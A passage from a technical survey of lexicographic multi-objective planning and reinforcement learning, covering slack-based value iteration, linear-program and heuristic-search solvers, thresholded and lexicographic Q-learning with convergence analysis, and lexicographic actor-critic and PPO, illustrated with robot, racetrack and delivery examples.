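1. At least one proper policy exists.
2. Every policy that might never reach the goal has an infinite expected cost on the first objective.

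The proof adds the objectives one at a time. The result was already known for a single objective, which is the ordinary shortest path problem. For each new objective, the best policy from the previous stage still satisfies all the bounds, so the new linear program has a feasible solution. The objective can't fall without limit, so the program also has an optimal solution. That solution's first cost must stay within a fixed distance of the optimum, so it is finite, and by the second assumption the solution must reach the goal.

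The second assumption applies only to the first objective. Lower objectives can have zero-cost loops, which helps when one of them penalises a rare event, such as hitting an obstacle. A robot could avoid that penalty forever by standing still, but if time is the first objective, standing still takes too long.

Lower-priority objectives can have loops with negative costs. If driving round a charging loop takes 1 minute and recovers 2 units of energy, a time slack of 3 minutes allows an average of three circuits. Without the time limit, the vehicle could circle forever and keep lowering its energy cost.

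The theorem doesn't cover a common way of putting safety first, which is to make the risk of an accident the first objective. Suppose a robot must cross a road to reach its goal, and crossing carries a risk of 0.1 while waiting at the kerb carries none. The lowest possible risk is zero, which the robot achieves by never crossing. If the slack is 0.05, the robot can cross in at most half of its runs, so no permitted policy is proper. Ranking risk first works here if the slack is at least 0.1, or if the planner considers only policies that reach the goal and measures slack from the best of those. The linear program does the latter automatically because it requires the whole unit of flow to reach the goal.

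### Searching part of the state space

The linear program has an unknown for every action in every state, including states that a sensible policy would never visit. Miura and colleagues' largest racetrack has about 75,000 states and nine actions, which gives some 670,000 unknowns. They reduce the work with heuristic search, which builds up the relevant part of the problem from the starting state.

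Their method uses I-dual, an algorithm that Trevizan and colleagues introduced for constrained shortest path problems in 2016. I-dual repeats these steps:

1. Take the states found so far and treat the unexplored ones at the edge as temporary goals.
2. Estimate the remaining cost of each objective from those edge states.
3. Solve a linear program for this smaller problem, including the estimates in both the objective and the bounds.
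4. Expand any edge state that the solution has some chance of reaching.

When the solution reaches no unexplored states, it solves the full problem, and it is optimal if the estimates never exceed the true remaining costs. An estimate that is too high could make a good route look worse than it is or appear to break a bound, so I-dual might never explore it. Low estimates preserve optimality but slow the search, because they lead I-dual to explore poor routes.

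Solving the problems in sequence can improve these estimates. The first problem has no bounds, so a standard planner such as LAO\* or LRTDP can solve it. LRTDP improves its estimates by simulating runs from the starting state. While either planner works on the first objective, Miura and colleagues also have it update lower estimates for the other objectives. These estimates remain valid in later problems because adding a constraint cannot reduce the best achievable cost. This variant requires every cost to be non-negative.

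Both planners stop slightly short of the exact optimum. The bound for later objectives may then be too tight by the planner's error ε, leaving that much slack unused. In the tests, ε was 0.01, and all the methods found the same values as the full linear program on the problems the linear program could solve.

### Racetrack, rescue and engine tests

Miura and colleagues tested three kinds of problem. In RaceTrack, a car's first priority is to reach the finish line in as few steps as possible, its second is to change velocity as little as possible, and its third is to avoid unsafe locations. In SearchRescue, a vehicle's first priority is to find a survivor and bring them to safety quickly, and its second is to save fuel. The third problem is to plan a route for a hybrid car and decide at each intersection whether to run its petrol engine. Travel time comes first, then energy use, then the number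 of times the engine switches on or off. This problem uses the road map around Amherst, Northampton and Holyoke in Massachusetts, with synthetic data.

SearchRescue was originally a constrained problem that limited fuel to half of what the fastest plan would use. The lexicographic version needs an allowable delay instead of a fuel limit.

The first tests compared the quality of LVI's policies and optimal ones. The (1 − γ)δ rule doesn't help in these undiscounted problems, because γ = 1 makes the local slack zero. Miura and colleagues instead tried a range of values for η and plotted the results against a range of values for δ. In one SearchRescue problem, LVI's costs jumped as η increased, while the optimal policies traded time for fuel more gradually. A similar difference appeared in one of the hybrid car problems.

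The advantage was smaller in RaceTrack. On one track, LVI failed to use extra time to improve the other objectives, but its costs on those objectives were not very different from the optimum. On the other two tracks, the methods had similar costs, although LVI's fluctuated more. These tests confirm that total slack allows finer trade-offs, but they don't show anything like the unlimited losses possible in theory.

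The other tests compared how long it took to find an optimal policy. These are the times in seconds when each objective with slack was allowed a slack of 1:

| Problem | All states | Full linear program | I-dual | LAO\* then I-dual | States generated by LAO\* and I-dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaceTrack, "blank" | 74,636 | 813 | 30 | 26 | 3,429 |
| RaceTrack, "sym" | 61,862 | 142 | 193 | 48 | 3,803 |
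| RaceTrack, "track1" | 14,270 | 85 | 187 | 81 | 7,818 |
| Hybrid car, Amherst–Northampton | 34,777 | 195 | 83 | 68 | 2,605 |
| Hybrid car, Northampton–Holyoke | 34,945 | 84 | 49 | 41 | 2,241 |

On the "blank" track, the search was about 31 times faster than the full linear program and generated fewer than 5% of the states. On "track1" it generated more than half of the states, so it saved almost no time. On that track, I-dual without the improved estimates took more than twice as long as the full program, because it solves a new linear program each time it expands the search. But with a slack of 5, LAO\* followed by I-dual took 18 seconds on the same track, compared with 159 for the full program.

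The search mattered most in SearchRescue. On a 5 × 5 grid where half of the locations might contain survivors, the problems averaged about 89 million states. The full linear program solved none of them within 60 minutes and 2 GB of memory. It was unlikely to fit, since 2 GB allows only about 22 bytes per state.

Each of the three search methods solved 17 to 28 of the 30 random problems in each setting, depending on the method, the slack and how much was unknown about the survivors. They generated only about 3,300 to 10,500 states on average. Average times ranged from 99 to 761 seconds, but they cover only problems that all three methods solved, so they leave out the hardest ones.

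### When local slack is still useful

The optimal method assumes a known starting state and a user who accepts randomisation. LVI suits cases where either assumption fails. A deterministic policy is easier to inspect, as Miura and colleagues acknowledge, and it always takes the same action in the same state. Someone checking a vehicle's policy might reasonably want to see one action for each junction rather than a random choice between several.

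LVI's limit also holds from every state. Vans that start all over a city can share one LVI policy, and each will stay within the slack in expectation, wherever it starts. The linear program can use a random starting location instead of a fixed one, but its limit then applies to the average across locations, so some vans could do much worse than others. Solving the problem separately for each location avoids this but requires a different policy for each one.

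Local slack is also practical when there are too many states to list and no single starting point for a search. With |*A*| actions and |*S*| states, LVI stores at most |*A*| permitted actions for each state. It never has to represent the full set of permitted policies, which can contain as many as $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies.

If the (1 − γ)δ rule leaves too little slack, a planner can raise η and then calculate how much each finished policy loses. For the van, raising η from 3.33 to 4 increases the parcels collected from 6 to 13 and uses 7 of the 10 minutes. The best deterministic policy would collect 17, but getting 13 doesn't require solving an NP-hard problem. The guarantee then comes from checking the finished policy, and it holds in every state only if the check covers every state.

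## Learning action values under a priority order, from 1998

LVI and the linear programs need to know the transition probabilities and rewards in advance. An agent without this knowledge can estimate action values from experience. Q-learning, the standard method for a single objective, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every action in every state. After a step from *s* to *s′* with reward *r*, it moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

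$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]$$

With ranked objectives, the agent keeps separate estimates for each objective. It needs a rule for choosing actions by several estimates at once, and the maximum in the Q-learning update has to change too. If each objective ran its own Q-learning, a delivery robot's estimates for parcels would be based on the assumption that it will later take whichever action delivers the most, even if the safety objective rules that action out. *gTLO* (2022) describes one version of thresholded Q-learning that makes this assumption and another that avoids it by accounting for the agent's selection rule.

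### Capping values at a threshold

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári's 1998 method sets a threshold for every objective except the last. The agent caps each action-value estimate at its objective's threshold and compares the capped estimates lexicographically. *Navigation In Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) writes this comparison as a recursive test. The action with the higher capped estimate wins, and if the two estimates are equal, the test moves to the next objective.

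Suppose the threshold on safety is 7, and the robot has three actions with estimates of (9, 3), (8, 5) and (6, 20) for safety and parcels. Capping the safety estimates at 7 gives (7, 3), (7, 5) and (6, 20), so the robot takes the second action.

Vamplew and colleagues compared thresholded Q-learning with weighted sums in 2011. Tercan and Prabhu report that thresholded Q-learning did much better when most of the Pareto optimal policies lay on concave parts of the Pareto front, where weighted sums cannot select them. It did worse when rewards arrived during a run rather than at the end, because action values cover only future rewards. For example, a robot that needs a total reward of 7 and has already collected 6 still looks for an action worth another 7.

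Capping creates exact ties above the threshold, but below it learned estimates almost never tie. Suppose two actions are both truly worth 6, and each estimate is the average of 1,000 returns with a standard deviation of 1. Each is typically off by about 0.03, so the robot's estimates might be 6.02 and 5.98. It then takes the first action, which is ahead only by chance, without considering parcels. More data shrinks the difference but hardly ever makes it exactly zero, so the agent needs a tolerance within which it treats two estimates as tied.

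The 1998 method also applies the cap inside the update, so the agent learns capped values. Li and Czarnecki (2018) showed in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this distorts the estimates in several ways.

One error comes from capping future values before discounting them. With γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 7, suppose an action has no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 10. The action is worth 9, above the threshold. But the update caps the next state's value at 7 and values the action at 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, so the action appears to miss the threshold.

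Random rewards cause another error. If an action ends the run with a reward of 0 or 14, each equally likely, its average reward of 7 meets the threshold. But capping each sample at 7 before averaging gives only 3.5.

Small errors in a neural network's estimates can also matter. Suppose the reward is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the threshold is −0.5 and γ is 0.99. If the network underestimates the capped value of the next state by more than about 0.005, a safe action will seem to fall below the threshold.

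Li and Czarnecki therefore learned uncapped values and kept every action within a fixed margin of the best estimate, which makes their method a learning version of LVI. They also changed exploration so that an agent exploring for one objective picks a random action from those acceptable under the higher-priority objectives. A car can then experiment with traffic rules without ignoring what it has learned about collisions. Each objective passes on only a set of acceptable actions, so a hand-written rule can replace the learned values for any objective. The agent trained at a four-way intersection drove on a ring road without further training and with no loss of performance.

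### Lexicographic Q-learning

Skalse and colleagues gave this approach a general form and a convergence theorem. In each state, their algorithm builds a series of nested action sets, starting with $\Delta_0(s)=A$:

$$\Delta_i(s)=\Big\{a\in\Delta_{i-1}(s):\;Q_i(s,a)\ge\max_{a'\in\Delta_{i-1}(s)}Q_i(s,a')-\tau\Big\}$$

The sets have the same form as LVI's, but they depend on the current estimates and can change after every step. The update for objective *i* considers only next actions that the higher objectives accept:

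$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a)+\alpha\Big[R_i(s,a,s')+\gamma_i\max_{a'\in\Delta_{i-1}(s')}Q_i(s',a')\Big]$$

Suppose γ = 0.9, τ = 0.1, and the robot has just delivered one parcel and reached a state with these estimates:

| Next action | Safety | Parcels | Accepted by safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 10.02 | 3 | Yes |
| *b* | 9.97 | 8 | Yes |
| *c* | 9.00 | 20 | No |

The target for parcels is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. Separate Q-learning would use action *c*, giving a target of 19. With no tolerance, only action *a* would remain and the target would be 3.7, even if *a* and *b* are actually equally safe.

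The agent usually filters the actions by each objective in turn and picks at random from those that remain. Occasionally it explores by picking at random from all actions, including those the top objective rules out, so the algorithm doesn't guarantee safety during learning. The probability of exploring must fall to zero, but slowly enough that the agent never stops exploring.

The selection rule in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) sets the tolerance to zero for the last objective. A positive tolerance there gives up some of that objective's value without helping a lower objective, since there is none.

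Skalse and colleagues describe the 1998 method as a special case of theirs with τ = 0. That description leaves out the caps, so it seems to fit only when the thresholds are too high for the caps to take effect.

They also allow the tolerance to be a proportion of the best estimate, which helps when nobody knows the scale of the rewards. A proportional tolerance can fail for a safety objective that counts collisions as negative rewards. If the best action avoids every collision, its value is 0, so the tolerance is also 0.

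### The conditions for convergence

Skalse and colleagues' theorem covers lexicographic Q-learning and two variants. SARSA replaces the maximum in the update with the value of the next action the agent actually takes, and Expected SARSA uses the average over the actions it might take. The theorem states that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

1. There are finitely many states and actions.
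2. All rewards are bounded.
3. Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy eventually ends the run.
4. For each action in each state, the learning rates α add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum. This requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often.
5. The tolerance τ is positive and smaller than the gap between the true values of any two different actions, for every objective in every state.

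The proof adds one objective at a time. In lexicographic Q-learning, the first objective's update ignores the others, so it is ordinary Q-learning and its estimates converge. Suppose the smallest non-zero gap between two actions is 0.5 and the tolerance τ is 0.2. Once every estimate is within 0.1 of its true value, estimated differences are off by at most 0.2. Truly tied actions stay within the tolerance, while worse actions have estimates at least 0.3 below the best and are excluded.

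From then on, the second objective's action values are learned in an ordinary MDP with a fixed, smaller set of actions. Early updates may have used the wrong actions, but later updates gradually correct the resulting errors. The same argument applies to each later objective. A second theorem extends the result to Double Q-learning, which uses one set of estimates to pick the next action and another to value it.

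Nobody can check the fifth condition in advance, because the gaps depend on the action values the agent is trying to learn. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is quite strong.

Read literally, the condition also rules out any problem in which two actions tie exactly, because their gap is zero and no positive τ is smaller than zero. These problems matter most because without ties, the top objective has a single best action in every state and the lower objectives never affect the policy. The induction for lexicographic Q-learning requires only that τ be smaller than every non-zero gap, which is probably the intended condition.

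Even with that correction, the theorem fails for SARSA and Expected SARSA. One example has a single objective, γ = 0.9 and a single decision between staying and leaving. Staying gives a reward of 1 per step, so staying forever has a discounted return of 10. Leaving gives a reward of 9 and ends the run. The two returns differ by 1, so τ = 0.5 should be small enough.

Now suppose the agent treats the two actions as tied and chooses at random. The state is then worth

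$$V=\tfrac12(1+0.9V)+\tfrac12\cdot 9\approx 9.09$$

and staying for one more step is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9.09, or about 9.18. This is only 0.18 better than leaving, so the agent continues to treat the actions as tied and never settles on staying. The proof assumes that the next action has the highest value in the permitted set, but the selection rule only guarantees a value within τ of the highest. Lexicographic Q-learning doesn't have this problem because its update uses the maximum, so it learns that staying is worth 10.

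### Choosing a tolerance without knowing the gaps

For any positive τ, Skalse and colleagues give a weaker guarantee. If the first four conditions hold, the long-run loss on each of the first two objectives, compared with a lexicographically optimal policy, is at most

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

This comes from the same geometric series as LVI's bound. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the policy converges, and Skalse and colleagues note that it might keep switching between actions whose values differ by exactly the tolerance.

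A larger tolerance on the first objective can't lower the best achievable value of the second, because it only adds actions to choose from. But it can lower the value of the third by any amount. In the toll example, allowing extra time cut the tolls but forced the vehicle onto a much rougher route.

An agent could instead start with a larger tolerance and reduce it over time. But if the tolerance shrinks faster than the estimates converge, the agent may keep excluding an action that is truly tied for best, and so learn the lower-priority objectives from too small a set of actions. Skalse and colleagues expect a slow enough reduction to work. They suggest linking the rate of reduction to how fast the estimates change, but do not prove that this works.

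They tested the effect of the tolerance in CartSafe, a simulation in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The first objective was to keep the cart inside a safe region, and the second was to keep the pole high. Using a neural-network version of lexicographic Q-learning, they varied the tolerance from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Performance changed fairly gradually with the tolerance, so an imprecise choice didn't cause a sudden failure in this task. With only two objectives, the test could not show the unlimited losses that are possible on a third.

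### Detours that never reach the goal

With a small tolerance for estimation error, the method stays close to a strict priority order. Tercan and Prabhu studied what happens when a user wants to give up a meaningful amount of performance on the top objective. They used mazes in which the first objective is to reach a goal and the second is to avoid bad tiles.

In one maze, the direct route takes two steps and crosses a bad tile, while a detour that avoids the tile takes four. The only reward for the first objective is *R* = 10 for reaching the goal, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. At the start, the direct route has a value of 9 and the detour 7.29, so accepting the detour requires a local slack of at least 1.71.

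One step from the goal, the robot can enter it for a value of 10, or bump into a wall and enter on the next step for a value of 9. A local slack of 1 or more allows the robot to bump into the wall. It then faces the same choice at the next step, so it may never enter the goal.

| Local slack | Clean detour at the start | Bumping into the wall at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Ruled out | Ruled out |
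| From 1 to just below 1.71 | Ruled out | Allowed |
| 1.71 or more | Allowed | Allowed |

Tercan and Prabhu show that a uniform slack can both allow the detour and force the robot into the goal only if γ is below about 0.62, far lower than usual. Bumping into the wall and entering the goal are equally good for avoiding bad tiles, so a robot that breaks ties at random would eventually reach the goal, but its rule doesn't require it to.

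LVI's bound doesn't help here, because a local slack of 1.71 permits a total loss of up to 17.1, more than the goal is worth. A total slack of 1.71 from the starting state would allow the clean detour and rule out any further delay. A uniform threshold also fails, because it must be no higher than 7.29 to allow the detour, and a threshold that low also allows bumping into the wall, which is worth 9.

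A longer maze has two rows of tiles with a penalty of 5 and two rows with a penalty of 4. Avoiding each row takes two extra steps, so a reasonable compromise would avoid only the worse tiles. Because of discounting, a detour near the goal loses more value than the same detour near the start. A slack that allows the robot to avoid the worse tiles near the goal therefore also makes it avoid the milder ones earlier.

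Tercan and Prabhu tried several fixes. They first switched to SARSA, hoping that the estimates would reflect what the agent does, but the policy kept oscillating. SARSA's standard convergence proof requires the agent to eventually choose the action with the highest learned value, but with slack, the agent chooses other actions to benefit a lower-priority objective.

They then let the first objective choose again after the second had filtered the actions. In the small maze, the robot would enter the goal because both options are equally clean. But this also requires a slack on the second objective, and the results were very sensitive to the combination of the two slacks.

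A third method, informed targets, updates the value estimates for the first objective using the next action that would be chosen under the second objective. If the robot would bump into the wall again, the update no longer relies on it entering the goal. This solves the original problem but creates a cycle. Once bumping into the wall becomes acceptable, its estimated value falls because the robot may do it repeatedly. When the value falls far enough, the action becomes unacceptable, the robot again plans to enter the goal, and the value recovers. Adding a buffer can stop these swings from changing the policy, but the final policy then depends on the initial estimates. The method was worked out only for two objectives.

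The fix with the strongest theoretical support adds the amount already spent or collected to the state. In Tercan and Prabhu's example, a driver has a budget for motorway tolls and wants to reach the most enjoyable city. If the state includes the remaining budget, a single reward can express both objectives. The driver receives the pleasure of the destination if the trip stays within budget, and a penalty proportional to the overspend otherwise. Tercan and Prabhu prove that this reward ranks complete trips in the same order as the thresholded rule, and ordinary Q-learning can then learn from it.

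That proof compares individual trips, so it doesn't guarantee strict priority when outcomes are random. Suppose one plan always stays within budget and gives a pleasure of 5. Another gives a pleasure of 20 with probability 0.9 but otherwise overspends, with a penalty of 10. The learner chooses the second plan because its expected reward is 17 rather than 5, even though it has a 10% chance of breaking the budget.

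Adding the budget also enlarges the state space. An agent that has not yet learned to stay within budget may avoid finishing its trips because every ending has a negative reward. With several thresholds, the agent must find out how many it can meet together, starting with the most important. It could add them one at a time or use a binary search, but it may be unable to tell an impossible combination from one that is slow to learn. Tercan and Prabhu's main alternative is to adjust the policy directly instead of learning action values.

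### Combining the objectives into one action value

The methods so far compare every available action, which is impossible when actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) handles continuous actions with soft Q-learning, which rewards the agent for spreading its choices over many actions as well as for performing the task well. The agent picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. This helps it find many nearly optimal actions for a high-priority task, which leaves more choice for lower-priority tasks.

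For each task *i* except the last, let $c_i(s,a)$ be 1 if the action is within that task's slack of the best one, and 0 otherwise. The combined action value for *n* tasks is

$$Q_{\succ}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\ln c_i(s,a)+Q_n(s,a)$$

The logarithm of 1 is 0, so acceptable actions keep their value for the last task. The logarithm of 0 counts as −∞, which gives every other action a probability of zero. Suppose the local slack is 1, and three actions lose 0, 0.8 and 3 on the first task and have values of 3, 8 and 20 for the second. The agent never takes the third action and takes the second about 99.3% of the time.

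Rietz and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration that lexicographic problems can be reduced to a single scalar reward. The result doesn't contradict the proof that no real-valued function represents the lexicographic order, because their reward can be −∞ and calculating it requires action values for all the higher-priority tasks, which change with the environment. These values have to be learned, so a user couldn't write the reward down beforehand.

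They prove that repeated soft updates converge to the best values within the permitted actions if there are finitely many. The practical version for continuous actions approximates the updates with neural networks, and the theorem doesn't cover that approximation. The slack is also local, so the method, like LVI, can't save unused slack for a later state.

The method's main practical advantage is that a robot can learn tasks separately and combine them later. The combined policy follows the priorities from the start, except where the learned values are wrong. However, the robot learned the lower-priority task's values with every action available, so it has to adapt them to the permitted actions. It can do this using stored data from the original training, without acting in the environment again. In simulated robot-control tasks, Rietz and colleagues report that their method kept to the priorities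 during learning, while the baselines traded conflicting tasks off against each other.

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, uses the same kind of mask to put people's welfare before an agent's own reward. In a small simulated world, people ask for water while the agent has its own task to do. A learned measure scores each action from 0 to 1 by the harm it could lead to, now or later. The agent may take only actions that score at least 0.5, or the highest-scoring actions if none does, and it chooses among them by its own reward. Balogh proves that if the agent's own values can be arbitrarily large and the rule leaves permitted values unchanged, forbidden actions must have a value of −∞. If those values always lie between −*M* and *M*, a fixed penalty above 2*M* is enough, much as a large enough weight can reproduce a strict order in a known MDP. The agents caused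 no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes, but guaranteeing this requires a correct model of what each action can lead to and scores within 0.1 of their true values. The world was also simple enough for 27 learned scores to cover every situation and action.

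## Lexicographic actor-critic and PPO, 2022

Alongside lexicographic Q-learning, Skalse and colleagues introduced a second family of algorithms that adjust the policy's parameters θ directly. These can also handle continuous actions, because a policy-gradient method only has to compute how the probability of the action it took changes with θ and doesn't have to list the other possible actions.

As in the constrained planning of Pineda and colleagues, each objective constrains the lower-priority ones through a single number, the level it reached, so the limit applies to the whole return rather than to single actions.

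### Keeping earlier objectives at their level

Let $K_i(\theta)$ be the expected return for objective *i*, and let $k_j$ be the level that training has already reached on each earlier objective *j*. The problem for objective *i* is

$$\max_\theta K_i(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad K_j(\theta)\ge k_j-\tau,\quad j=1,\dots,i-1$$

A planner measures the tolerance τ from the true optimum, but a learner can only measure it from the level it has reached. If a delivery robot's safety score levels off at 7 when 10 is possible, a tolerance of 0.2 allows a score as low as 6.8.

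The Lagrangian adds a price $\lambda_j$ for falling below each earlier level:

$$L_i(\theta,\lambda)=K_i(\theta)+\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda_j\big(K_j(\theta)-k_j+\tau\big)$$

The algorithm moves θ uphill on the Lagrangian and moves the multipliers downhill:

$$\theta\leftarrow\Gamma\Big[\theta+\beta^i\Big(\nabla K_i(\theta)+\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda_j\nabla K_j(\theta)\Big)\Big]$$

$$\lambda_j\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\;\lambda_j+\zeta\,\big(k_j-\tau-K_j(\theta)\big)\big\}$$

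Here $\beta^i$ and ζ are step sizes, whose superscripts in this section are labels, not powers. Γ returns θ to the nearest permitted value if a step takes it out of range. In practice, the learner replaces the returns and gradients with estimates from sampled runs.

Suppose the robot reached a safety score of 10, with τ = 0.2 and ζ = 0.1. If its score drops to 9.5, it is 0.3 below the permitted level of 9.8, so λ rises by 0.03 at each update. If the score recovers to 9.9, λ falls by 0.01 at each update until it reaches zero. Because λ rises only after the score drops below the permitted level, the robot may pass through unsafe policies during training. Skalse and colleagues claim safety only for the final policy.

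### Step sizes in order of priority

The obvious way to use these updates is to finish one objective before starting the next. Skalse and colleagues expected this to be slow and to need a lot of data when many different policies are optimal for an objective. They therefore train on all the objectives at once, using step sizes of different orders. From fastest to slowest, these are:

1. the critics, with step size α
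2. the policy on objective 1, with $\beta^1$
3. the multipliers, with $\zeta^1$
4. the policy on objective 2, with $\beta^2$
5. the multipliers, with $\zeta^2$, and so on.

Each step size eventually becomes negligible compared with the one before it. The multipliers share a single step size, which starts as the fastest, $\zeta^0$, and switches to $\zeta^i$ once objective *i* has converged. As with the learning rates in Q-learning, the values of each step size must sum to infinity over time, while their squares must have a finite sum. For example, after *t* updates the first four step sizes could be $t^{-0.6}$, $t^{-0.7}$, $t^{-0.8}$ and $t^{-0.9}$.

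While objective 1 is still improving, the algorithm keeps resetting $k_1$ to the latest estimate of $K_1$. The estimate therefore never falls below $k_1$, so $\lambda_1$ falls to zero and stays there. The algorithm starts protecting objective 1 when it judges that the objective has converged and stops resetting $k_1$.

That judgement matters when estimates are noisy. Suppose the best possible safety score is 10, but the algorithm fixes $k_1$ after a lucky batch of runs that averaged 10.3. With τ = 0.2, the robot needs a score of at least 10.1, which no policy can reach. The multiplier then keeps rising, and parcels count for less and less relative to safety.

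### One gradient with changing weights

The separate policy updates add up to a single one. Each objective's own update contributes $\beta^i\nabla K_i$, and every lower objective *j* contributes another $\beta^j\lambda_i\nabla K_i$ to protect it. The total is

$$\theta\leftarrow\Gamma\Big[\theta+\sum_{i=1}^m c_i\,\nabla K_i(\theta)\Big],\qquad c_i=\beta^i+\lambda_i\sum_{j=i+1}^m\beta^j$$

where *m* is the number of objectives. With two objectives, $c_1=\beta^1+\lambda_1\beta^2$ and $c_2=\beta^2$. Using the step sizes above, suppose safety is still improving after 1,000 updates, and that after a million updates the multiplier has risen to 20:

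| | After 1,000 updates | After 1,000,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta^1$ | 0.0079 | 0.000063 |
| $\beta^2$ | 0.0020 | 0.0000040 |
| $\lambda_1$ | 0 | 20 |
| $c_1$ | 0.0079 | 0.000143 |
| $c_2$ | 0.0020 | 0.0000040 |
| Weight on safety relative to parcels, $c_1/c_2$ | 4 | 36 |

The relative weight is always $\beta^1/\beta^2+\lambda_1$. The first term grows on a schedule the user sets in advance, and the second depends on how well the policy keeps to the safety level.

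At any moment the algorithm is maximising a weighted sum, and it takes little more work to program than a sum with fixed weights. But nobody has to know the right weight. A fixed weight on safety can become too small when there are more parcels to gain, whereas a multiplier keeps rising as long as the robot's safety score is below the permitted level.

### The A2C and PPO versions

Skalse and colleagues applied the scheme to two standard algorithms. The first, lexicographic advantage actor-critic (LA2C), uses the gradient

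$$\nabla K_i(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[A_i(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s;\theta)\big]$$

where $A_i(s,a)$ is the advantage of the action for objective *i*. The factor $\nabla\log\pi$ is the same for every objective, so the weighted gradient is the ordinary A2C gradient with a combined advantage, $\sum_i c_iA_i(s,a)$.

Each objective has its own critic, $V_i$, whose error after a step is

$$e_i=r_i+\gamma_iV_i(s')-V_i(s)$$

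As in ordinary A2C, this error estimates the advantage and also updates the critic, by adding $\alpha\,e_i\nabla V_i(s)$ to its parameters. The parcel critic estimates how many parcels the current policy will deliver, regardless of how that policy chooses its actions, whereas lexicographic Q-learning estimates the most parcels that the safety objective allows.

Suppose the robot takes a shortcut close to some people, and its advantages are −0.1 for safety and 3 for parcels. With the weights in the table, the combined advantage relative to parcels is

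$$4\times(-0.1)+3=2.6\qquad\text{and later}\qquad 36\times(-0.1)+3=-0.6$$

The same experience makes the shortcut more likely after 1,000 updates and less likely after a million.

The second algorithm, lexicographic PPO (LPPO), uses the penalty form of PPO:

$$K_i^{\text{PPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb E\Big[\frac{\pi(a\mid s;\theta)}{\pi(a\mid s;\theta_{\text{old}})}A_i(s,a)-\kappa\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(s;\theta)\,\|\,\pi(s;\theta_{\text{old}})\big)\Big]$$

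The constant κ sets the strength of the penalty, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty is the same for every objective, so the combined version subtracts $\kappa(c_1+\dots+c_m)D_{\text{KL}}$. In the example, the penalty relative to the parcel term grows from 5κ to 37κ, so the policy makes smaller changes to improve the parcel objective as the weight on safety rises.

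For their theoretical result on LPPO, Skalse and colleagues replace the advantage with a critic that estimates the current policy's action values, $Q_i(s,a)$.

The multiplier update needs estimates of the returns themselves, because these gradient formulas cannot be used to tell whether safety has fallen. If the new and old policies are the same, the PPO ratio is 1 and the penalty is 0. A policy's average advantage over its own actions is always 0, so $K_i^{\text{PPO}}$ is then 0 for good and bad policies alike. The average of $\log\pi(a\mid s;\theta)\,A_i(s,a)$, commonly used to estimate the A2C gradient, is also 0 for any policy that always takes the same action in each state.

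### Shrinking and fixed tolerance

The published algorithm shrinks the tolerance τ to zero during training, so it targets the strict lexicographic order. The tolerance keeps Slater's condition satisfied along the way. It must shrink faster than the slowest of the policy's step sizes. For example, if that step size is $t^{-0.9}$, τ can be 1/*t*.

Suppose a robot chooses only how far to exceed its safest speed. At an excess of *x*, its safety score is $10-x^2$ and it delivers $10x$ parcels. With a tolerance of τ on the safety score, the largest allowed excess is $\sqrt\tau$, and the multiplier that makes this excess optimal is $5/\sqrt\tau$. As τ falls from 0.25 to 0.01 and then 0.0001, the multiplier rises from 10 to 50 and then 500. As τ approaches 0, the robot's speed approaches its safest speed and the number of parcels it delivers approaches zero.

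Holding τ fixed at a total slack δ turns the constrained problem into the slack problem, except that the learner measures slack from the level it reached. With δ = 0.25, the best excess speed is 0.5, which delivers 5 parcels.

But the combined update doesn't necessarily find this solution. The robot's speed settles where the pull of the two objectives balances, at

$$x=\frac{5}{\beta^1/\beta^2+\lambda_1}$$

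so the slack solution needs a total weight of 10. Once $\beta^1/\beta^2$ exceeds 10, the weight on safety is too large even with the multiplier at zero, and the multiplier can't go below zero to compensate. When the ratio reaches 100, the excess speed is 0.05 and the robot delivers half a parcel. The paper's conditions require this ratio to grow without limit, so in this example the robot ends up at the strict optimum even with a fixed tolerance.

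If the ratio $\beta^1/\beta^2$ stays constant at 4, parcels affect the policy from the beginning, and safety levels off at about 8.44 instead of 10. The algorithm then records 8.44 as the level to protect.

Training on one objective at a time avoids both problems. The robot first maximises safety alone and records a level of 10. It then follows the gradient $\nabla K_2+\lambda_1\nabla K_1$, without the extra $\beta^1$ term, and the multiplier can settle at 10.

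A fixed tolerance also has to suit the scale of each reward. A tolerance of 0.2 allows a 2% loss if the best return is 10 and a 20% loss if it is 1. Qiu, Wang and colleagues make this objection to the policy-based framework in *LPPG-RL*, and say that users need prior knowledge and repeated tuning to choose the thresholds.

### Training together or in turn

Skalse and colleagues compared simultaneous and sequential training of LA2C and LPPO in CartSafe, the cart-and-pole task they also used to test the tolerance in Q-learning. They also ran both algorithms with and without second-order derivatives in the loss, which describe how the gradient changes as the parameters change.

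All the versions had similar costs for leaving the safe region, and LA2C kept the pole higher than LPPO. The order of training and the second-order terms seemed to affect performance only slightly. There is therefore little evidence that simultaneous training is much better than sequential training on this task, although CartSafe is a small problem with only two objectives. The advantage Skalse and colleagues had in mind might appear when an objective has a larger and more varied set of optimal policies. Sequential training looks like the safer choice for someone who wants real slack.

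Skalse and colleagues separately measured how learning time grows with the number of objectives. For each trial, they generated 30 random problems with 256 or 512 states, four actions and varying numbers of rewards. They added random noise to the rewards and counted the episodes until an agent's average reward per episode became stable.

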